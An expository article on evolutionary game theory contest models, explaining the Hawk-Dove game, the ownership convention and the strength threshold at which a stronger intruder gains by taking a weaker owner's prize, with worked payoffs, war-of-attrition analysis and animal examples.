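# When Fighting Ability Overrides Ownership in Contest Models

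## Contests, stable strategies and the rule that owners keep what they hold

Contest models use game theory to study disputes over a prize only one side can have. For example, two animals may want the same territory, mate or web. Each can fight or give way, and the better choice depends on what the other does. Biologists built these models in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour, and philosophers and social scientists have since used them to explore how ownership could arise without law.

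The best-known result is that rivals can settle a dispute peacefully by leaving the prize with whoever already holds it, even when holding it gives no advantage in a fight and doesn't make the prize worth more. That result comes from models of equally strong rivals, but real rivals differ in size, weapons and skill. A strong enough newcomer may do better by taking the prize than by respecting ownership.

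The models began as an attempt to explain why animals of the same species often threaten, push and display at each other without doing serious harm. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz argued that they hold back so as not to endanger the survival of the species. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a different explanation based only on advantage to the individual (Leimar and McNamara, 2023, *Game theory in biology*). Game theory had until then dealt with people who reason about their choices, but it can apply to animals whether or not they reason, because "natural selection replaces reason" (Maynard Smith, 1989, *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*). Animals inherit ways of behaving, and the ways that lead to more offspring become more common. Payoffs in these models are therefore changes in the number of offspring an animal can expect.

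### The Hawk-Dove game

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) set out the standard model of a contest, the Hawk-Dove game, in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. People often credit the game to Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara point out that that paper analysed a more complicated computer simulation of several strategies, including retaliation. In the Hawk-Dove game, a contestant can play Hawk or Dove. A Hawk escalates and carries on until the opponent retreats or somebody is injured. A Dove displays, and retreats if the opponent escalates. Winning the prize adds V to a contestant's payoff, and losing an all-out fight subtracts D.

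| Own move | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − D)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

When two Hawks of equal strength meet, they fight, and each has an even chance of gaining V or losing D. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the prize and the Dove leaves unhurt with nothing. Two Doves display rather than fight, and each gets the prize half the time.

Every other payoff in the table is relative to zero, which is what an animal gets by walking away and may still include a decent chance of finding another territory tomorrow. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, explains that the penalty for losing is therefore the difference in expected future reproduction between an animal that fought and lost and one that retreated. D measures this difference, so the same wound can give one animal a much larger D than another.

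When V is larger than D, fighting another Hawk has a positive expected payoff, so escalating beats retreating whatever the opponent does, and everybody fights. The outcome changes when the loss from injury exceeds the value of the prize. If V = 10 and D = 40, two Hawks that meet expect −15 each, a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 10 while the Dove gets 0, and two Doves average 5 each. A lone Hawk in a population of Doves therefore does better than the Doves around it, and Hawks spread. Doves also spread when they are rare, because getting 0 against Hawks is better than losing 15 on average, so neither strategy can take over permanently.

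What can last is a mixture. Suppose that an opponent escalates with probability P. Playing Hawk against that opponent yields, on average,

P(V − D)/2 + (1 − P)V,

and playing Dove yields

(1 − P)V/2.

Escalation becomes more common when its average payoff is higher than the payoff from not escalating, and rarer when it is lower. The population settles only where the two payoffs are equal, at P = V/D. With V = 10 and D = 40, P is one quarter, so both contestants escalate in one encounter out of sixteen. The average payoff per encounter is 3.75.

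A population of only Doves would have averaged 5, so fighting reduces the average payoff by a quarter. The animals show some restraint, since most encounters end without injury, but Grafen remarks that the simplest models still predict much more fighting than would be good for the population as a whole.

The figure of one quarter could mean that each animal escalates a quarter of the time, or that a quarter of the animals always escalate and the rest never do. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, worked out which of these a finite population tends towards when it starts with pure Hawks, pure Doves and animals that randomise. Chance events favour the randomisers, but the probability that they take over stays below one however large the population is, so a lasting split into Hawks and Doves remains possible. In both cases, a stranger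 that an animal meets escalates with probability V/D.

### What makes a strategy stable

The resting point at V/D is an example of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), one that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone follows it. A strategy here specifies what an individual does in every situation it may face, and it may include randomising.

Maynard Smith and Parker define the idea with two conditions. Write E(I, J) for the expected payoff to an individual that plays strategy I against an opponent that plays J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of the following holds:

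- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare mutant meets the common type in nearly all its encounters. If it does worse than the common type in those encounters, it dies out, and the first condition covers that case. If it does equally well, the outcome depends on the rare encounters with other mutants. The second condition is that the common strategy does better against mutants than mutants do against each other, which stops the mutant from spreading. Economists call a strategy that no alternative beats when nearly everyone plays it a Nash equilibrium, and the second condition adds protection against mutants that tie with it.

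The Hawk-Dove mixture needs that protection because the first condition never holds for it. When everyone escalates with probability P = V/D, Hawk, Dove and any blend of them earn the same. Against a mutant that escalates with some other probability Q, the common strategy earns D(P − Q)²/2 more than the mutant earns against its own kind. This difference is always positive, so the mixture is stable. In the numerical example, it is 11.25 for a pure Hawk mutant and 1.25 for a pure Dove.

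Maynard Smith and Parker stress that one can show a strategy to be an ESS only against a specified set of alternatives. None of the strategies considered so far depends on differences between the contestants, so this analysis leaves out the options open to an animal that could notice such a difference and act on it.

### Three ways in which rivals can differ

Maynard Smith and Parker thought most real contests asymmetric, and they sorted the differences between rivals into three kinds.

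A payoff asymmetry exists when one contestant has more to gain from winning, or more to lose from giving up. The owner of a territory may have spent time exploring it, settling boundaries with neighbours and building a nest. An intruder has made no such investment, so it would lose less by leaving.

Two contestants have an asymmetry in fighting ability when one is more likely to win an all-out fight. Biologists call this ability resource-holding potential, or RHP. It includes size and weapons, as well as circumstances outside the animal's body, such as the better position one insect can have when grappling with another.

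An uncorrelated asymmetry is a difference that both contestants can see and that affects neither the value of the prize nor the odds of winning a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker write of such asymmetries, "No example can be given". They suspect that every real difference between two animals has some effect on payoff or fighting ability.

Maynard Smith and Parker built their theory on a case they did not expect to find, in which the contestants differ only in ways that have no effect on strength or value, because it answers an objection in advance. Suppose that an intruder retreats from an owner who is very slightly larger. A sceptic could say that so small an advantage cannot explain the retreat. But if a difference with no effect on strength or value can settle a contest, the size advantage does not have to explain it. Maynard Smith and Parker made clear that they were not denying that real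 differences exist, but claiming "only that they need not exist" for a convention to settle a contest.

One near-example comes from California, where male swallowtail butterflies (*Papilio zelicaon*) occupy hilltops and females come there to mate. A strange male that meets an occupant soon leaves. A researcher named Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in darkness on the other's day. After two weeks he released both on the same day. Because each had been the occupant, occupancy no longer distinguished them, and they fought a long and damaging contest.

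An experiment by Hans Kummer on hamadryas baboons comes closer still to isolating ownership. Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched, then let the second male in. The second male made no attempt to take her. Kummer later reversed the males' roles, using another female, and again the first arrival kept the female. Since each male deferred to the other, a difference in strength cannot explain both results. A difference in how much the female was worth to each male might, and Maynard Smith and Parker concede that the owner may have had slightly more at stake because he had already put effort into winning her over.

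A convention alone could settle contests, but that does not show that it usually does. Looking back in 1989, Maynard Smith thought that field workers' attempts to prove the prize was worth more to owners were mostly irrelevant, because ownership would settle the contest anyway. Based on later evidence, Leimar and McNamara think instead that owners tend to win mainly because they fight better or value the prize more.

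### The ownership convention between equal fighters

Suppose now that every contest is between an owner and an intruder who know their roles, are equally strong and value the prize equally. An animal can then follow a rule that depends on its role. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, gave the name "Bourgeois" to the rule of playing Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder, so that an animal fights if it holds the prize and gives way if it does not. A plainer name for this rule is the ownership convention.

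As before, V = 10 and D = 40, and each individual is the owner in half of its contests. When everyone follows the ownership convention, an owner keeps the prize and gets 10, an intruder leaves and gets 0, and nobody is hurt, so the average payoff is 5. The table gives the payoffs to a rare individual that follows a different strategy in this population.

| Strategy of the rare individual | As owner | As intruder | Average |
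|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership convention | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always Dove | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Hawk with probability 1/4 | 6.25 | −3.75 | 1.25 |
| Always Hawk | 10 | −15 | −2.5 |
| Hawk as intruder, Dove as owner | 5 | −15 | −5 |

Every alternative does worse, so the ownership convention meets the first and stricter of the two ESS conditions. The separate columns show why. An owner whose rival will leave gets the whole prize by standing firm, but only half by playing Dove. An intruder whose rival will fight expects (V − D)/2 from attacking, which is −15 here and negative whenever D exceeds V. If D were only 4, the intruder would expect 3 from an attack, and respect for ownership would break down even between equally strong rivals.

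The convention also displaces the old mixture. In a population that escalates a quarter of the time and ignores ownership, an animal that follows the convention earns 3.75, the same as everyone else. But against a follower of the convention, another follower averages 5, while an animal that randomises averages only 1.25. The mixture therefore fails the second ESS condition once animals can tell owners from intruders, and the convention can spread from small numbers.

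If the two roles are swapped, every number in the table stays the same, with the columns exchanged. The reverse ownership convention, under which the holder gives way and the newcomer fights, therefore also yields an average of 5 without injury, and deviating from it lowers an animal's payoff by just as much. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, note that in this game the reverse convention is an ESS exactly when the ownership convention is. They add that any other difference both animals could easily see would also work, so the rule could be that the one facing the sun plays Dove. Maynard Smith compared the arrangement to tossing a coin.

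When followers of opposite conventions meet, both escalate half the time and both give way the other half, for an average payoff of −5 each. In a population of these two types, the majority does better and keeps growing, so the convention that starts out more common takes over. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in *Avoiding the bullies*, using simulations in which individuals met at random and learned from their own payoffs. As long as differences in power were small, each population settled on one of the two conventions, and across many runs the two came up equally often.

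The same two conventions are stable in wars of attrition, where rivals try to outlast each other instead of risking injury. Yet animals that routinely give up their territories to newcomers are hard to find, and explaining why requires a model of how owners and intruders live between contests. The Hawk-Dove game leaves this out. It also assumes that every animal gets a turn as owner, so an intruder that gives way now can expect others to give way to it later.

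The assumption of equal strength matters just as much. The intruder in the table expects −15 from an attack because the odds of winning are even. Better odds raise that figure, and above a certain probability of winning it becomes positive, even if the owner is sure to fight back. When the intruder is visibly stronger, the owner's prior arrival favours retreat but its weakness favours attack. This raises the question of which difference should decide the contest.

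## How large a strength advantage breaks an ownership convention

Whether a stronger intruder gains by attacking an owner that will fight back depends on the intruder's chance of winning and on how much a defeat would harm it relative to the value of the prize.

Maynard Smith and Parker modeled a contest between a large animal and a small one. The large animal wins an all-out fight with probability x, which lies between 0.5 (no advantage) and 1 (certain victory), and the small animal wins with probability 1 − x. Both animals know for certain which of them is larger. Size is the only difference between them in this model, but the arithmetic stays the same if one also owns the prize, because ownership itself gives them a second cue to act on without changing the odds or the payoffs.

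### The override threshold

An intruder that walks away gets 0. If it attacks an owner that fights back, it gains V with probability x and loses D with probability 1 − x, so it expects

xV − (1 − x)D.

Attacking beats walking away when this figure is positive, which means when x(V + D) is larger than D. Dividing by V, and writing a for the ratio D/V, turns the condition into

x > a/(1 + a).

The override threshold is a/(1 + a). If the intruder's chance of winning is below this threshold, the intruder does better to leave, and a population can keep respecting weaker owners. Above the threshold, attackers do better than animals that hold back, and respect for weaker owners breaks down.

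With V = 10 and D = 40, a is 4 and the threshold is 0.8. The table lists each side's expected payoff when a stronger intruder attacks and the weaker owner resists.

| x | Stronger intruder expects | Weaker owner expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −15 | −15 |
| 0.6 | −10 | −20 |
| 0.7 | −5 | −25 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −30 |
| 0.9 | +5 | −35 |
| 0.99 | +9.5 | −39.5 |

At x = 0.7 the intruder would win most of its fights, but its expected payoff from attacking would be negative because a defeat loses four times as much as a victory gains. Each additional percentage point of x raises the expected payoff by 0.5, since the difference between winning and losing is V + D, or 50. The expected payoff reaches zero at x = 0.8 and rises to 5 at x = 0.9.

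Equivalently, an intruder benefits on average from attacking when its odds of winning are better than a to 1. If the harm from losing is twice the value of the prize, the intruder needs odds better than 2 to 1.

| a = D/V | Override threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 19 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

Raising the penalty for losing protects weak owners well at first, but with diminishing returns. Increasing a from 1 to 4 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, but raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 requires an elevenfold increase in a. An intruder that wins 99 fights out of 100 is deterred only if D exceeds 99V, which for a prize worth 10 means a loss of more than 990.

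Losses of that size are possible only when the prize is small, since an animal can't lose more than all its future offspring. An intruder with x = 0.99 will respect a weaker owner only if the prize is worth less than about one per cent of the intruder's reproductive future. A single meal might be worth that little, but a breeding territory could hardly be. When x is exactly 1, no value of D protects the owner, because an intruder that is certain to win never suffers that loss. Only losses that winners also suffer could keep such an intruder away.

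### Why a weaker owner gives way under the strength rule

The strength rule tells an animal to fight if it is the stronger and give way if it is the weaker, whoever owns the prize. To see when this rule is stable, suppose that every stronger intruder attacks. A weaker owner that resists expects

(1 − x)V − xD,

which is negative when x is greater than 1/(1 + a). With a = 4, that limit is 0.2, and x is never below 0.5. The weaker owner should therefore leave, however slight the attacker's advantage. The same holds for any a above 1, so whenever losing costs more than the prize is worth, the strength rule is stable at every strength gap. The ownership convention is stable only up to the override threshold.

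At x = 0.7, a weaker owner expects −25 from a fight, but under the ownership convention it still does well to be ready for one, because the intruder leaves and the owner keeps a prize worth 10. This works because each animal in the Hawk-Dove game chooses its move without seeing the other's. If the owner could see an intruder commit to an all-out fight before choosing its own move, it would do better to run, and an intruder that could count on this would attack. The override threshold is therefore best read as an upper limit on the strength advantage that a convention can withstand.

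Maynard Smith and Parker reached the same threshold by studying a rule under which the smaller animal always wins. They found, to their surprise, that this rule can be stable, provided that a is greater than x/(1 − x). This is the override condition, since in both cases a stronger animal must gain by holding back from a weaker one that will fight. The rule, which they called "paradoxical", requires that defeat does more harm than the prize is worth, that the animals know for certain which of them is larger, and that the size difference is an unreliable guide to who would win. Animals in such a population never fight, and a large mutant that starts a fight runs a real risk of injury.

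A convention that favours owners requires less deference from large animals than the rule that the smaller animal always wins, because a large animal has to give way to a smaller one only when it is the intruder. But when a strong intruder meets a weak owner, the convention is no easier to sustain than that rule.

### Contests with two differences at once

*The role of asymmetries in animal contests* (Hammerstein 1979), a working paper that became a journal article in 1981, combines ownership and size in one model. Each animal is either the owner or the intruder, which does not affect the payoffs, and either the larger or the smaller, which does. In territorial disputes between funnel-web spiders (*Agelenopsis aperta*), relative weight and ownership are the main influences on how a contest runs and who wins it, according to *Game Theory in the Ecological Context* (Riechert and Hammerstein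 1983).

An animal may be the larger owner in one contest and the smaller intruder in the next, so a complete strategy needs a move for each of four roles: larger owner, smaller owner, larger intruder and smaller intruder. Because a larger owner always meets a smaller intruder, and a smaller owner a larger one, Hammerstein split the game into these two kinds of encounter and looked for the stable outcomes of each.

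When V = 10, D = 40 and x = 0.7, the prize can stably go to either the owner or the intruder in each of the two encounters, so there are four possible rules.

| Rule | Larger owner meets smaller intruder | Smaller owner meets larger intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership convention | Owner keeps the prize | Owner keeps the prize |
| Strength rule | Owner keeps the prize | Intruder takes it |
| Reverse ownership convention | Intruder takes it | Intruder takes it |
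| Weaker animal wins | Intruder takes it | Owner keeps the prize |

Each of these rules decides every contest by a single aspect, rather than adding an ownership bonus to each animal's size and comparing the totals. All four yield an average payoff of 5 without injuries, so the population does equally well under any of them. If x rises to 0.9, only the strength rule remains, because each of the other three requires a stronger animal to give way to a weaker one in at least one of the encounters.

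Hammerstein's model also subtracts T from each animal's payoff when both display for a long time and neither escalates. T doesn't change the override threshold, because under each of the four rules one animal always stands firm and the other always leaves. Without a rule, T lowers the payoff for two Doves that display at length from V/2 to V/2 − T each.

The two less familiar rules may result partly from the game being so simple. Riechert and Hammerstein report that only "commonsense" outcomes, such as a win for the owner or for the stronger animal, seem to remain when animals can choose among finely graded levels of aggression instead of just Hawk and Dove.

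The ownership convention and the strength rule predict different winners only when the owner is the smaller animal, so an observer who sees large owners repel small intruders cannot tell which rule they follow. Maynard Smith and Parker met this problem in great tits, which breed more successfully in woods than in hedgerows. When the zoologist John Krebs removed a territorial male from a wood, a male from outside took his place. The newcomer evidently wanted the territory, but he may have left the first male alone because that male had arrived earlier, because that male was bigger or older, or because the two had already settled their ranks in a winter flock. Maynard Smith and Parker could not tell which explanation was right.

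### Why stronger intruders can't stably attack some of the time

*A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten 1988, first circulated as a working paper in 1978) shows that if two opponents always have different roles, such as owner and intruder, every evolutionarily stable strategy is pure, meaning that it prescribes one definite move for each role. This holds even when an animal has incomplete information about its opponent's role. A stable strategy therefore cannot have stronger intruders attack weaker owners on some occasions and leave them alone on others. Among equals that ignore their roles, by contrast, the only stable outcome is a mixture of escalation and retreat.

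The reason is how mutants fare against each other. Suppose stronger intruders attack, and weaker owners resist, just often enough that a stronger intruder does equally well by attacking or leaving. A mutant that always attacks when it is the stronger intruder, and otherwise behaves like everybody else, then does as well as the others. In the game between equals, aggressive mutants did worse as they became common, because two of them would meet and both would escalate. Here two mutants can never meet as stronger intruders. If one is the stronger intruder, the other is the weaker owner and behaves like any other animal in that role. The mutants therefore do no worse as they become common, and nothing drives their numbers back down.

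Maynard Smith and Parker had proved the same thing for their own model of unequal strength. A balance point exists below the override threshold, but the population moves away from it after even the smallest disturbance. With V = 10, D = 40 and x = 0.7, one in six of the stronger animals and half of the weaker ones escalate at the balance point. This point separates populations that move towards the strength rule from those that move towards respect for weaker owners.

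### Which rule a population ends up with

In a population that has so far ignored both size and ownership, every animal escalates a quarter of the time. At x = 0.7, a stronger animal that always escalates averages 6.25 and a weaker one averages 1.25, while an animal of either strength that never escalates averages 3.75. The stronger animals will therefore come to escalate more and the weaker ones less, and the population moves to the strength rule. The same happens, but more slowly, when x is barely above 0.5.

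This agrees with Maynard Smith and Parker's reason for doubting that the smaller animal often wins by convention in nature. Whenever such a convention is stable, the strength rule is stable too, and populations reach the strength rule from more starting points. A convention that favours weaker owners faces the same difficulty, so it can survive alongside a visible difference in strength only if it starts out common enough.

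The size of the head start the ownership convention needs depends on x. V and D are still 10 and 40. If the shares of animals that fight satisfy both conditions in the table, weaker owners gain by resisting more often and stronger intruders gain by attacking less often, so the population moves towards the convention.

| x | Weaker owners that resist | Stronger intruders that attack |
|---|---|---|
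| 0.6 | More than 33% | Fewer than 20% |
| 0.7 | More than 50% | Fewer than 17% |
| 0.75 | More than 67% | Fewer than 15% |
| 0.79 | More than 91% | Fewer than 14% |

Respect for weaker owners is therefore fragile well before it becomes impossible. At x = 0.6, it can persist even if many weaker owners flee. At x = 0.79, a stronger intruder does better by attacking if one weaker owner in ten gives up without a fight. At x = 0.8, respect fails even if every weaker owner fights.

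Past wins can play the same role as ownership. *A game model for dominance relations among group-living animals* (Matsumura and Kobayashi, 1998) extends Hammerstein's model to any visible difference between two animals, and considers what happens when the winner of past contests gradually becomes the weaker of the two, for example by growing old. With the numbers used here, suppose the old animal's chance of winning a fight drops from 0.7 to 0.3. Its rival would now win seven fights in ten but would still lose 5 on average by challenging, so the old animal keeps getting the prize. If the old animal's chance drops to 0.15, the rival expects to gain 2.5 by attacking, and the convention breaks down.

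A population may also follow ownership when the strength gap is small and strength when the gap is large. The switch might come at x = 0.6 in one population and x = 0.75 in another, and both conventions are stable. Suppose an intruder with a 0.7 chance of winning meets a weaker owner. If the switch comes at 0.75, the owner will fight, and the intruder loses 5 on average by attacking. If it comes at 0.6, the intruder will attack, and the owner loses 25 on average by resisting. Matsumura and Kobayashi remark that even a "wise" individual that always went by strength could not succeed in a population with a different switching point.

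Any switching point from 0.5 up to the override threshold is stable, and V, D and x don't determine which one a population has. The model doesn't require a single switching point, because each strength gap is a separate encounter with its own stable outcomes. A population could in principle respect owners at x = 0.55, ignore them at 0.6 and respect them again at 0.7, but a single switching point is the easiest rule to inherit or learn.

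Such a mixed rule may also arise in a way that depends less on accidents of history. According to *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, animals in fairly similar roles may let the owner win if owners tend to be the favoured side anyway and an intruder can't tell when it has met an exception. Ownership then serves as a rough sign of who would have the advantage.

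Matsumura and Kobayashi wanted to explain dominance, the pattern in which one member of a group regularly gives way to another. In a study they cite of Japanese macaques, one animal reliably displaced the other in 611 of 630 pairs. Strength can't easily account for all such rankings. Among female macaques, younger sisters commonly rank above older ones, and in male macaques, zebras and some lizards and birds, rank depends on how long an animal has belonged to the group. Matsumura and Kobayashi suggest that kinship or length of membership can decide contests as ownership does in the simpler model. If they are right, an animal should rank above a stronger companion only when the strength gap is below the override threshold, and it should lose its position if it becomes much weaker than its subordinate.

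Dominance is an awkward test of the model, though, because members of a group know each other. Maynard Smith and Parker had declined to count dominance hierarchies as evidence for their theory, reasoning that an animal's behaviour probably depends on its earlier encounters with the same opponent. An animal that gives way may be following a rule about kinship or responding to the memory of an earlier loss.

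### Sharing the prize

In the contests described so far, one animal always gets the whole prize. Matsumura and Kobayashi also allow a strategy called Retaliator, which begins by displaying and escalates only if the opponent does. Two Retaliators never fight, and in this model they split the prize evenly.

Sharing can survive a larger strength gap than ownership can. With V = 10 and D = 40, a stronger animal that attacks a Retaliator gives up a certain 5, half of the prize, so attacking is worthwhile only if its expected payoff exceeds 5. This requires x above 0.9. The general limit is (1 + 2a)/(2 + 2a), halfway between the override threshold and 1. The limit would be lower if sharing involved a display that reduced each animal's payoff, as in Hammerstein's model. A reduction of 2, for example, would lower it to 0.86.

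The following table lists the stable outcomes for V = 10 and D = 40 by the owner's chance of winning a fight, so it covers both weaker and stronger owners.

| Owner's chance of winning | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Intruder takes the prize |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Intruder takes it, or they share |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Owner keeps it, intruder takes it, or they share |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Owner keeps it, or they share |
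| Above 0.9 | Owner keeps it |

The reverse ownership convention has the same limits as the ordinary one. A strong owner gives up its prize to a weaker newcomer only if its chance of winning is below 0.8.

Sharing lasts over a wide range, but it doesn't withstand much disturbance. If enough stronger animals start attacking, weaker animals that retreat do better than those that retaliate. As more of them retreat, attacking pays better, and the population can shift to the strength rule, under which the stronger animal takes everything. The reverse shift doesn't happen, because when stronger animals attack, a weaker animal gains nothing by fighting back. Matsumura and Kobayashi therefore consider the strength rule more stable than sharing.

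### When the prize is worth more than a defeat costs

If a is below 1, the ownership convention fails even between equals, and whether the weaker animal fights depends on x. Let V = 10 and D = 5, so a = 0.5. At x = 0.6, both animals gain by fighting, with expected payoffs of 4 for the stronger and 1 for the weaker. At x = 0.7, the weaker animal's expected payoff from fighting is −0.5, so it does better to leave. The threshold is x = 1/(1 + a), which is two thirds here. Closely matched animals therefore both fight, while a clearly outmatched animal gives way even if it owned the prize. If Retaliators are present, closely matched animals may share instead.

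Something like this happens in wild sheep. Maynard Smith and Parker cite Geist's observations of *Ovis dalli*, in which a ram's rank on joining a new group depends partly on the size of his horns, and rams clash only with opponents of about their own size. This fits a population in which a is below 1, but it fits equally well with fighting in which defeat is serious and rams of similar size have no clear difference to go by, so the pattern alone doesn't show how serious a defeat is.

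The value of *a* depends partly on what an animal can expect elsewhere, since winning matters more when the loser has nowhere else to settle. Male red grouse that fail to get a territory in autumn usually die in the winter. That should make *V* large and *a* small, and lead to frequent serious fights. Maynard Smith and Parker expected more escalation in such species than in those whose losers can settle elsewhere, but they weren't sure this pattern exists.

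### When the two sides have different stakes

Rivals rarely value the prize equally or suffer equally from a defeat. Matsumura and Kobayashi also worked out the thresholds for this case, and each depends on the stakes of the animal deciding whether to give way. A stronger intruder's choice depends on whether x exceeds a/(1 + a), where a is the intruder's own D/V. Provided that the owner will resist, how much the owner would suffer from a fight does not affect this choice. A weaker owner facing a certain attack chooses according to whether x exceeds 1/(1 + a), where a is now the owner's D/V.

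Leaving sharing aside, the two comparisons give four possible situations.

| | Weaker owner would leave if attacked | Weaker owner would fight even a sure attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger intruder would not attack an owner that resists** | Ownership and strength can each decide | Owner keeps the prize |
| **Stronger intruder would attack an owner that resists** | Intruder takes the prize | Both fight |

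The right-hand column applies only if the prize matters a great deal to the owner. Suppose x is 0.7 and the owner would gain V = 60 by keeping the prize and lose D = 20 in a defeat. The owner expects +4 from a fight, even though it will probably lose. An intruder with V = 10 and D = 40 expects −5 and leaves, so the weaker owner is secure without any convention. If the intruder's D were only 10, the intruder would also expect +4, and the two would fight.

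The stronger animal can also respect ownership of one prize but not another. Again let x be 0.7, and let a defeat cost the stronger animal 40. If the prize is food worth 10 to it, the threshold is 0.8, so it may respect the other's possession. If the prize is a mate worth 30, the threshold drops to 0.57, and it expects to gain 9 by attacking. Matsumura and Kobayashi point out that an observer could see one animal consistently beat another in contests over mates but find no clear winner between them over food.

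The stronger side's own D sets the override threshold, so a widening strength gap can undermine an owner in two ways. It raises the intruder's chance of winning, and it may also reduce the harm the intruder suffers when it loses, since a weak opponent can do less damage. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* models this connection with a single trait, fighting ability, that determines both the probability of winning and the cost of losing.

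The two effects can together break a convention that would survive either alone. The prize in this example is worth 10 to the intruder.

| Intruder's x | Intruder's D | Override threshold | Intruder expects from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 40 | 0.80 | −5 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.80 | −2.5 |
| 0.70 | 25 | 0.71 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 0.71 | +1.25 |

The intruder gains by attacking if x rises from 0.7 to 0.75 and the loss from defeat, D, falls from 40 to 25, but neither change is enough on its own.

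A strong animal may, however, have more to lose than a weak one. Matsumura and Kobayashi note that D, the loss from a defeat, may be lower for old animals because they have less of a future to lose. By the same reasoning, D could be high for a strong animal in its prime. Suppose an intruder has a 0.85 chance of winning. If its D is 40, it expects +2.5 from an attack and takes the prize. If its D is 70 because it has more of a future to lose, the threshold is 0.875, it expects −2, and it leaves the weaker owner alone.

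## Contests of persistence, where strength and the value of the prize combine

A convention can protect a weaker owner in the Hawk-Dove game because the loser of a fight suffers sudden, heavy damage. In many other contests, two animals push or display at each other without such damage. Both use up time and energy, and the one that keeps going longer wins the prize. Male dung flies struggle like this over females. One male guards a female while she lays her eggs, and another sometimes grasps her and tries to take her. According to Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker's *Dung fly struggles*, these contests follow the rules of a game called the war of attrition, and the attacker is almost always the larger male.

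### How the war of attrition works

In Maynard Smith's war of attrition, each contestant chooses how long to persist. Costs build up for both until one quits and the other takes the prize. Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, contrast this with a fight between two Hawks, in which only one side is injured. In the war of attrition, the winner also bears costs, but only until the loser quits. A contestant prepared to persist for an hour therefore bears very little cost against an opponent that leaves after a minute.

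Take two equal rivals that value the prize at V = 10 and pay 1 per unit of time. If every animal persisted for the same time, a mutant that persisted slightly longer would win every contest, so no fixed time is stable. The stable outcome is for persistence times to vary at random, with animals quitting at a constant rate of 0.1 per unit of time. Staying then costs 1 per unit of time, and the chance that the opponent quits is worth 0.1 × 10, which is also 1, so no persistence time does better than another. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* gives the general solution, in which the cost x that an animal is prepared to pay has the probability density

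p(x) = e^(−x/V)/V.

The average animal is prepared to spend 10, but the contest ends when the first of the two quits, so each spends only 5 on average. Each wins half the time, which is worth 5 on average. The expected net gain from competing is therefore zero, the same as from walking away.

### The V/K rule

Strength affects this game through K, the rate at which an animal's costs build up. A stronger animal has a lower K because it tires more slowly or takes less harm from each minute of struggle. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981), Geoff Parker and Dan Rubenstein studied contests in which both K and the value of the prize, V, differ between the two sides. Under their rule, an animal persists if its V/K is higher than its opponent's and otherwise retreats.

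The ratio V/K is the longest time an animal could struggle for a certain win and still break even. Suppose an owner and an intruder both have V = 10, but the owner has K = 2 and the intruder has K = 1. The owner breaks even at 5 units of time and the intruder at 10, so the intruder takes the prize. With these values of K, the owner keeps the prize only if it values it more than twice as much as the intruder does.

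| Owner's V | Owner's V/K | Intruder's V/K | Who gets the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | Intruder |
| 15 | 7.5 | 10 | Intruder |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | Neither side has the advantage |
| 25 | 12.5 | 10 | Owner |

Ownership helps here only if it raises V or lowers K. In the Hawk-Dove game, an owner with V = 10 and D = 40 could keep its prize against an intruder with up to a 0.8 chance of winning. The V/K rule gives owners no such margin. If both contestants value the prize equally, an owner with K = 2 loses to an intruder with K = 1.9.

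### Why rare mistakes defeat the weaker side's threat

The opposite rule looks workable at first. Suppose that owners with K = 2 always persist and intruders with K = 1 always leave. An intruder has no reason to challenge an owner that would hold out for 10 units of time or more. Holding out that long would cost the owner at least 20 for a prize worth 10, but the owner never incurs this cost if nobody challenges. Game theorists have long known that the unequal war of attrition has a range of such equilibria. *Coevolution of the reckless prey and the patient predator* (2021) states that in these equilibria one player quits immediately and the other is prepared to wait at a cost no smaller than the value of the prize.

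An ownership convention is weak if the owner's threat to fight is never tested. Parker and Rubenstein call what an animal does when it has to fight its "reserve strategy". If no owner ever has to fight, an owner that would hold out for 3 units of time does as well as one that would hold out for 30. Selection does not act on the difference, so the reserve strategy can drift until challenging an owner becomes worthwhile. In lecture notes, Geritz (2011) proves that when strategies depend on roles, an ESS must be strictly better than every alternative in each role. An untested threat cannot meet this condition, whether it is the owner's or the stronger animal's, so the game has no ESS if animals never make mistakes.

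Rare mistakes about ownership test the threat to persist. The rule is still that owners persist and intruders leave, but each animal occasionally misreads its role, and owners and intruders are equally prone to error. A fight now breaks out whenever an intruder takes itself for the owner. In such a fight, the real owner loses 2 per unit of time and the mistaken intruder loses 1. Since neither knows which it is, each expects to lose 1.5. As in the contest between equals, selection adjusts persistence until the expected gain from staying equals the expected loss. This happens when animals that believe they are owners quit at a rate of 0.15 per unit of time, because 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. They then hold out for 6.7 units of time on average.

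An intruder that correctly identifies its role can now do better by breaking the rule. It loses 6.7 on average in outlasting the owner but wins a prize worth 10, for a net gain of 3.3, so the convention that protects the weaker owner collapses.

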